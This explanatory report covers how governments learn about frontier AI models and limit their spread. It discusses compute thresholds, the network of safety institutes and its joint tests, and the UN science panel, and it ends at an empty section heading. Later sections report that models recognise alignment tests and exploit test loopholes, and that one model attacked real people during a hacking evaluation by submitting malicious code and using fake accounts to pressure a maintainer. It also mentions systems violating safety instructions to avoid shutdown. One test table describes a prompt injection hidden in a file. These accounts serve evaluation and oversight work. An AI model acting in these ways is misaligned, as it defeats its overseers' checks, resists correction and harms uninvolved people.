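# Keeping governments informed about frontier AI and limiting the spread of dangerous models

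## What governments need to know, and how models spread

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build nearly all frontier models, but people in almost every country use them and can be harmed by their misuse. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), no middle power (an influential country other than those two) can match American or Chinese AI capabilities on its own. A government without a leading AI company therefore depends on others to learn what the newest models can do, how much harm they could cause if misused, and whether any of them has already caused harm.

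Events in June 2026 showed that other governments depend on Washington for access to frontier models. The American developer Anthropic had just announced that it was extending access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government directed the company to cut off all foreign access, though it later lifted the restriction (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). The US government in turn depends on the companies for information. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the firms that build the models hold most of the insight into their strengths and weaknesses.

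Officials need to know what a model can do, who can use it, how firmly it refuses harmful requests and how well its developer protects it from theft. Some of the use that matters most happens inside the company before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists among its priorities secure infrastructure that would let outside authorities know when internal use of AI crosses a regulatory threshold.

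### Models, weights and safeguards

Definitions of frontier AI tend to avoid numbers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, defines it by its capabilities and sets no fixed size, because the boundary shifts as the technology progresses and developers give models new tools and permissions.

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights are a computer file, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets other people use the model through its own service or a partner's, so it can watch for misuse, repair a fault or cut off a customer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. It need not be open source, since the developer may keep the training data and code private. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026)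 stresses that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can undo the release.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might give the model a hacking exercise, or compare how novices manage a laboratory task with and without its help. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

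Safeguards are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. With a closed model, the filters run on the developer's machines, where users can't remove them. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can leave the filters out and retrain the model until it stops refusing. The Singapore Consensus describes safeguards on released models as relatively easy to remove, so evaluators should test what an open-weight model can do without them.

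A government can learn about a model in four ways. The developer may disclose what it knows, by choice or because a law requires it. A government body that tests advanced AI models, usually called a safety institute, may run its own evaluations. Another government may share what it has found. Or the government may investigate for itself, through intelligence work or by inspecting data centres. Relying on disclosure requires trust in the company, and relying on a report from abroad requires trust in the government that sends it. An institute's own tests require less trust, but the developer or its home government can refuse the access they depend on. Espionage doesn't require anyone's consent, but it is a poor way to find out how a model behaves across thousands of test questions.

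Proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more people or organizations, can happen in four ways. A developer may release the model's weights. An intruder or a disloyal employee may steal them. A rival may use distillation, training its own model on a stronger model's answers to acquire some of its abilities. Another developer may train a comparable model from scratch.

Independent development is the hardest of these to prevent, because it keeps getting cheaper. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Because of this trend, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) suggests that controls on computing may influence when a capability becomes available, and to whom, more than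 whether it does. On that view, controls lengthen the adaptation time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, during which defenders can fix vulnerable software or stock medicines.

### Training compute as a yardstick

Lawmakers want to pick out the models that deserve scrutiny before anyone has tested them. Most have turned to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second and measures the speed of a computer.) A standard estimate for language models is

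C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters (for practical purposes, the weights) and D the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training text. The 6 comes from the way training works. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes roughly four more. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the ones in use.

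Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly five times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk" and places extra duties on its developer. It is a little under half the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025. The order required developers to report the results of safety tests on models above that threshold, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). Training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a developer on that trend would go from 4.8 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in little more than half a year.

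Compute is a practical measure to use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring it, that developers can estimate it before they build a model, and that data centre operators may be able to confirm it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues against relying on evaluations as the main trigger because they cannot account for every risk that an advanced system might pose.

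However, compute is a crude measure of danger. The formula gives the same 4.8 × 10²⁵ for a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80 trillion tokens, but that model is a quarter of the size, which makes it much cheaper to run and therefore easier to spread. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with fewer operations, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. The California report also points out that compute doesn't measure how a developer distributes a model or how widely people adopt it, and advises against using it alone.

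Rules that count only training compute also miss later gains in ability. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more compute while it works on an answer. Two users of the same model can therefore get very different performance, depending on how much compute each can afford. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold rules and found none that imposes a duty based on this later use. Training compute can also understate what a distilled model can do, since a student model can acquire abilities that took far more compute to develop in its teacher. And regulators mostly have to trust the compute figures that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical mechanism for checking them in any of the jurisdictions it examined.

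Researchers still disagree about whether to keep compute thresholds, drop them, or combine them with more direct measures of risk. The case for combining them seems strongest. Regulators can use a compute threshold to identify early, and with little effort, which models to examine, and then use evaluations to determine whether a given model is dangerous.

### The nuclear comparison

Many proposals for limiting the spread of AI borrow from the control of nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so. Two institutions come up often: the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which most states gave up the right to nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

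Sastry and colleagues compare training a model to enriching uranium. Both are slow and expensive, depend on equipment that is hard to make, and yield something with peaceful and harmful uses. Nuclear regulators keep careful accounts of who makes the material, where it goes and how its owners use it, and governments could in principle track advanced AI chips in a similar way, from the factory to the data centre. Chips may be easier to regulate in one respect, because a single company controls some steps in their production, whereas between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods (goods with civilian and military uses) on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states.

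The other attraction is the treaty's bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar bargain, in which states would have to join a common system of regulation to get access to the latest AI chips.

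Such bargains are hard to strike. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. One study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. The study also concludes that the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a benefit in limiting further spread. American proposals on AI face the same suspicion today, because a group of advanced states that rations chips or models can look like a cartel to states outside it.

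The comparison with enriched uranium fails for model weights, which cost almost nothing to copy. A country that wants twice as much enriched uranium must enrich twice as much. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the 400-billion-parameter model in the example above takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Whoever obtains a copy also avoids the expense of training. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so producing a million tokens, enough for several novels, takes about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or one sixty-millionth of the compute used in training.

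Sastry and colleagues observe that knowing how to design a nuclear weapon has often not been enough to build one, because the builder still needs the material. Released model weights, by contrast, let a person with moderate expertise skip the large amount of computing that training requires. AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that chips give off no radiation for border detectors to find, private companies lead its development, and governments do not share a view of its dangers comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima.

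Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that it is useful to learn which nuclear methods would fail for AI. That seems right. Nuclear-style accounting suits chips, which someone has to manufacture and ship, and it can delay the training of new dangerous models. It can do much less once a model file is public, though a user still needs some hardware to run the model.

### Four kinds of international body

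Ho and colleagues drew on existing organisations and earlier proposals to list institutions that might handle these problems internationally. They argue that national rules may fail even within a country, because people can use AI products from abroad and the effects of accidents and misuse cross borders. They identify eight tasks, from safety research to controlling inputs such as chips, and group them under four types of institution.

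| Body | Purpose | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little existing research; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states adopt them and perhaps check compliance | IAEA; International Civil Aviation Organization | Slow procedures; getting states to join |
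| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and widen access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spreading dangerous capabilities along with useful ones |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers computing power and models for safety work | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to models; drawing researchers away from AI companies |

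States might report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An organisation might review each country's regulators, as the civil aviation body does, or inspectors might visit large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect that more intrusive checks will be harder to agree on. They suggest rewarding members with access to AI or computing resources. They also mention that members could refuse to import AI from countries without a certificate, just as states close their airspace to flights from uncertified jurisdictions.

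Access to powerful AI is the most obvious reward for accepting controls on its spread, but every grant of access risks spreading it. The paper therefore proposes that the Collaborative restrict the movement of its model weights and perhaps exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. The Commission carries less of this risk because it would provide assessments and need not share models, and the paper describes its aim as worthwhile in most circumstances.

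### Informing governments without helping rivals

A government preparing for a new capability needs a detailed assessment, including which kinds of software a model can break into, how much expert help it needs and which safeguards failed in testing. A rival developer can use the same details to learn what is possible and where to direct its own research. Testing poses a similar problem because extensive access to a model produces a large set of its answers, which can be used to train another model through distillation.

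Ho and colleagues note that states may fear losing secrets to adversaries through international inspectors, and Sastry and colleagues warn that even a visit to count chips might reveal other sensitive information. Nuclear negotiators addressed this problem with "information barriers", devices that confirm a fact about a warhead while hiding the rest of its design. An AI equivalent might show an inspector only whether a computation complied with the rules, if engineers can make it secure.

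The alternative, secrecy, has a poor record. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. One author in Hatz's review infers from this that key ideas about powerful AI would leak at a similar rate even under comparable security. Another study in the review argues that secrecy damages the trust that cooperation requires.

British government testers needed early access to new American models to warn their own government in time, but in the autumn of 2026 that access worried the White House. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the testers, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. By 11 October it had reversed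 the request, as The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph.

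## The network of government safety institutes

Government safety institutes compare methods for testing frontier models through an international network. Several countries agreed to create it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

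*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), published shortly before the San Francisco meeting, described the network as more a gathering of separate bodies than a single organisation. It had no formal rules for admitting members or making decisions. It has no legal powers, so it cannot force companies to hand over models or members to share results.

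The network has kept its original ten members. China is not one of them, although it and the United States are the main homes of frontier developers. Adan, Guest and Araujo expected the United States and its allies to be reluctant to invite the Chinese government. They suggested bringing in Chinese university centres, research organisations or prominent individuals as associates or observers, who could join working groups but not vote.

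In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* pointed out that the new name omits the word "safety".

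The United States has also dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026, NIST removed the word from the name of its AI consortium, which will focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, MeriTalk reported. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives US reasons for taking part in the network, including countering "authoritarian influence" and advocating US interests.

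The new name probably reflects what all ten members can still agree on. Members can measure a model without taking a view on whether it is too dangerous to release, so an American administration that dislikes binding safety rules can support that work. The network's work has changed less than its name, because its joint tests were about method from the start.

### The joint tests

The network has published three joint exercises. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first, a pilot in November 2024. According to the American government's fact sheet on the San Francisco meeting, they tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on multilingual ability and on whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. Two institutes might therefore publish different scores for the same model,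 and a minister reading both reports could mistake the difference for a disagreement about the danger.

Singapore led the next exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). The list of participants includes every member except the United States. They tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A language model graded the answers and people reviewed them. The effectiveness of the safeguards and the reliability of the automated grader both varied by language. An institute that tests only in English could therefore overestimate how well a model's safeguards protect people who use other languages.

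The same nine members then tested agents, models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. Britain led a strand on cybersecurity, and Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 158 tasks for the Singaporean strand, half on each risk. The participants translated the tasks from English into eight other languages. They tested two models as agents, a larger closed one and a smaller open-weight one, and used two more as judges. The report identifies the four models only as Models A to D.

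| Type of task | Example | What counted as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Find a fake passport | The agent refuses |
| Harmless request with a hidden malicious instruction | Read a file that contains an order to send the user's money to a stranger | The agent does the task without obeying the hidden order |
| Harmless request that is vague or risky | Send information to a contact when several people share the name | The agent asks for clarification, or finishes without causing harm |

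Singapore ran these tests with a software tool called Moonshot, and France and South Korea ran variations of their own. Human annotators then checked the judges' verdicts. The participants calculated two main figures:

Pass rate = tasks that humans marked as a pass ÷ all tasks

Discrepancy rate = tasks on which human and judge disagreed ÷ tasks that the human could assess

Technical failures affect the two figures differently. Suppose an agent passes 60 tasks out of 100, fails 20, and breaks down on the other 20 so that they can't be assessed. Its pass rate by this formula is 60%, although it behaved safely in 75% of the tasks that could be assessed. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request outright or, on the vague tasks, if it could not work the tools. The pass rate therefore measures competence as well as safety.

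Limited language support made the scores even harder to interpret. The developer of the smaller agent listed only three of the nine languages as supported (English, French and Hindi), and the developer of one judge listed only English. A poor result in Telugu or Kiswahili could come from weak safeguards, an agent that misunderstood the task or a judge that misread the answer.

The participants also had to settle practical questions that do not arise when one institute works alone. Translating the tasks was fairly simple, but the tools were written in code, and the participants had to agree which parts to translate. Some of the original test sets used a language model to imitate the tools, and its replies varied between runs. To compare languages fairly, the participants replaced these imitations with fixed tools they wrote by hand. For the cybersecurity strand, the report has one appendix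 on the effects of different prompts and another on bugs in the virtual machines, the simulated computers on which such tests run.

Seah and colleagues say the exercises did not focus mainly on test results or model capabilities, because agent testing is so new. Members have therefore learned how to test, but very little about how dangerous a particular frontier model is.

Members did not share the work equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) recorded each institute's role in the three exercises and found that the institutes that led each one also ran the models. Kenya annotated answers at first and later wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them, but the paper found no record that it ran a model. In the twelve African evaluation projects the paper also studied, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing, funding or model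 access never gained more than partial independence. The records cannot show whether Kenya could have repeated the agent tests alone, but designing tasks is not enough to let a government check a model for itself.

### The best-practice document

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers tests that a computer can grade and is for third-party evaluators (organisations that test models they did not build).

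The members advise evaluators to decide exactly what they want to measure before choosing a test. Evaluators should also check that the test is neither too easy nor too hard to separate the models, and that its questions have not leaked into training data. Scoring rules should be the same for every model, but prompts may differ when the aim is elicitation, which means finding the most each model can do. A tester who skips elicitation may report that a model lacks an ability that a better prompt would have revealed.

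Elicitation can also inflate scores if testers tune their prompts to the particular questions in the test. As a starting point, the members suggest using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Testers should not look at the final set while tuning. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 5 for exploration, 150 for tuning and 45 for the final score.

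A small final set of questions makes the score less certain. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, the range of scores to expect on similar questions, is 74% to 89%. By the same kind of calculation, a model that answers 37 of 45 correctly (82%) has an interval of about 69% to 91%. An evaluator with few questions must therefore choose between tuning the prompts well and measuring the result precisely.

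The rest of the guidance covers running tests and catching errors. Evaluators should start with small trial runs, keep complete logs and record whether the safeguards were on. They should read transcripts for signs of cheating, such as looking up answers online. They should also compare their scores with published ones, because a company that hosts a model may run it in a degraded form.

This is sound advice, but it leaves out most of the tests relevant to severe danger. The document excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model helps people carry out harmful tasks, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

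### What members share and what they withhold

Members publish their methods, general lessons and much of their software. Adan, Guest and Araujo considered four kinds of information low-risk to share: how a country set up its institute, which models to test and for what, testing software, and definitions of an incident. But when the members published their points of agreement in February 2026, they listed what evaluators should share as an open question (UK AISI, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*).

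The Canadian post recommends tailoring disclosure to the recipient. The public should learn a test's purpose, method and limits. Developers may need full details of a weakness to repair it. Evaluators could also send jailbreak methods securely to trusted government bodies, such as the network's members. Test questions about weapons or cyberattacks should go only to vetted recipients who need them. Evaluators should also keep many ordinary questions private, since a model trained on them will score well whatever its real ability.

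Results from unreleased models are harder to share. Adan, Guest and Araujo warned that companies might refuse voluntary testing if they knew the findings would circulate widely, and that governments would hesitate to pass on results with implications for national security. An institute might also withhold details of a model's design, or successful elicitation techniques, for fear of helping rivals. Thurnherr (2025) argued in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Sharing would help most when an institute has no access of its own to a model, but companies and governments also have most reason to refuse in those cases.

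The more sensitive exchanges seem to happen between pairs of governments. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported that Britain and the United States have agreed to share information and develop evaluations together. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that covers information on frontier risks and capabilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). No public agreement appears to entitle all ten members to see what British or American testers find before a model is released.

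### Access before release

The British institute's early access to models depends on promises that eight major developers made in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. They agreed to let the institute check their models before launch, but The Logic reported that it then had difficulty getting access. In August 2024 the American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on risks. It also planned to work with the British institute to give the companies feedback on safety.

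Testing remains voluntary in both countries. In August 2026 the White House completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, which companies can choose whether to join (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Voluntary access can work well when all sides want it. Companies benefit from outside experts looking for faults, and governments learn about a model while there is still time to prepare for it or ask for changes.

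Events in autumn 2026 showed how easily Britain could lose that access. In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations without first giving it to the British institute. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had not done this before. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra model that same week. Both companies launched further models on 22 September, and two days later Politico revealed that the White House had asked for new models to be kept from the British testers until an American review.

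The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official defended it partly by saying "they're American companies". Britain had no contract or treaty to invoke. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that the reversal in October, which also covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind, followed lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

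### Models that suspect a test

Early access is less useful if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. In December 2026, the British institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

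A model that considers this possibility will not necessarily change its behaviour. If it does, however, a test can be badly misleading. Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but misbehaves 20% of the time when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of cases, the testers will observe

0.96 × 0% + 0.04 × 20% = 0.8%

In ordinary use, where the model might rarely suspect a test, the rate of misbehaviour could be close to 20%. The 20% is invented, but the calculation shows why a low rate in testing is weak evidence of safety in use.

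Testers cannot fix this by discarding every run in which the model mentions a test, because a model may suspect one without writing it down. The NAAIMES guidance makes this point and recommends that evaluators report any suspicion they see and its likely effect on the results. It calls measuring unspoken suspicion an open line of research.

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

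Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often. The researchers therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real.

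### Evidence that developers redact

Evaluators who get good evidence may not be free to publish it. In November 2026 METR, an independent American evaluator outside the network, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

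That concern is reasonable, but outsiders must then take METR's conclusion largely on trust. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues define independent evaluation partly by whether evaluators can communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer. METR kept some independence by publishing its estimate and disclosing the redactions. However, the company decided how much of the supporting evidence other governments could read.

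### The value of a voluntary network

The case for the network is that common methods are useful even if nobody has to adopt them. Adan, Guest and Araujo argue that compatible procedures make it easier for countries to run evaluations and for companies to work with testers in several countries. Institutes can also agree on technical practices faster than traditional standards bodies can, and some of these practices may later gain legal force. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible, and the network is working on how to achieve both.

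The network's lack of powers may also keep the United States in it. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, although The Straits Times reported in October that his position appeared to be shifting. The United States, the network's most important member, would probably have left if the network could demand models or enforce rules.

Sceptics can answer that the other members depend on the United States anyway. It is not listed as a participant in two of the three joint exercises, and it can ask its companies to withhold models from its closest partner. Companies decide what to submit, and under a voluntary arrangement they can stop if testing becomes inconvenient. Members other than Britain and the United States are in an even weaker position. Canada has an agreement on safety research and testing with the Canadian developer Cohere, according to the Government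 of Canada's *Question Period Note*. That agreement does not help Canada learn about an unreleased American model.

The network's defenders are right that shared testing methods are useful. Ten governments that test in comparable ways can understand one another's reports and make better use of any model they obtain. But the sceptics are right that the network does not provide early warning, because its members still need someone to tell them about the models they cannot obtain. Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed a clearing house with secure procedures, like those national financial intelligence units use to exchange information. It could spare institutes from repeating one another's work, but could pass on only what companies and their home governments allowed the testers to share.

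## The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations panel

Most governments have no institute that can test a frontier model and do not belong to the network of governments that do. Two bodies review published research and write for every government, including these. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley Park summit of 2023. The other is a panel of 40 experts that the United Nations appointed in February 2026. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second.

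### How experts write the Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park asked for the report, and its first edition appeared in January 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute runs its secretariat together with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

More than 30 people wrote the second edition, published in February 2026. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A full draft then went to senior scientists, civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. Bengio and colleagues explain that it also went to an advisory panel, to which 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member. China nominated an adviser, but the United States did not.

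The advisers give technical comments but cannot veto any of the text, because the writers have full discretion over the content. Where experts disagree, the writers set out the competing views. On jobs, for instance, they note that some economists expect new jobs to make up for those lost, while others expect much lower employment and wages. For AI progress up to 2030, they present four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. A disclaimer says the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any government that supported it. The writers can therefore be frank, but no government has committed itself to their findings.

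The 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their attacks. They could not determine whether attackers or defenders will gain more. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The report also considers loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the abilities this would require but were improving in relevant areas.

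### The United Nations panel and its mandate

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The Secretary-General holds an open call and proposes 40 names, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, UN employees are ineligible, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The final list includes two Americans, two Chinese nationals, and experts from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

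The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, alleging close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

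The panel must publish one report a year and may add thematic briefs. It reviews existing research and may not prescribe policy. The resolution also excludes military AI from the panel's scope. The panel has little money of its own. The UN provides its secretariat from existing resources, and the panel's first report acknowledges contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

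### The panel's first report

The panel's members first met in March 2026 and published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. It covers a much wider range of subjects than the Safety Report, including health, education, human rights and culture. A comprehensive report is due in 2027.

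Much of the UN panel's report concerns countries that use AI but do not build it. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China has 15%. About 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The panel also gives examples of harm that a test in English would miss. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

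The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. The panel warns that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may get it too late to act, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma".

The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. When the Assembly appointed the panel, the British representative urged the members to agree on and publish rules for handling evidence and differences of opinion. Such rules would help readers, who cannot tell from a broad consensus which findings the members disputed.

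### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The resolution that created the panel also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. The first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants and representatives of over 170 countries, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), a page from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

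The panel presented its report to the full meeting. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) says that the panel's co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations, because these would have politicised its role as a source of evidence. The Dialogue produces only a summary by its own co-chairs. The panel's findings could therefore inform what delegates said in Geneva, but did not oblige anyone to act.

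Delegates also came with different priorities. In written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. At a later discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some participants said the report had broadened the UN's attention from capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the Geneva talks abstract. The Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Before then, its co-chairs are to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for AI governance.

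### The American and Chinese positions

The United States opposes both bodies. Its representative told the General Assembly that they were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and that the UN should not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. "We totally reject global governance of AI," the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said at a summit in New Delhi that same month, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). By June the US position allowed some cooperation. A State Department official opposed global standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). A White House adviser sent to Geneva spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

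The American objection is weak against the panel, which can only describe research. It is stronger against the Dialogue, because governments could later build rules on its nonbinding common understandings on governance.

China voted for the panel and wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. Its representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". In Geneva, the Chinese ambassador Jia Guide said countries should be free to choose AI products without being forced to take sides, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). Supporting the panel probably has few drawbacks for China, since the panel cannot inspect Chinese laboratories. An emphasis on capacity-building also suits China because it offers its own models abroad and is founding a World AI Cooperation Organization,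 which 29 countries have agreed to establish. But if the panel followed China's advice, it would have less time for the dangers of frontier models.

### Independence and access to company data

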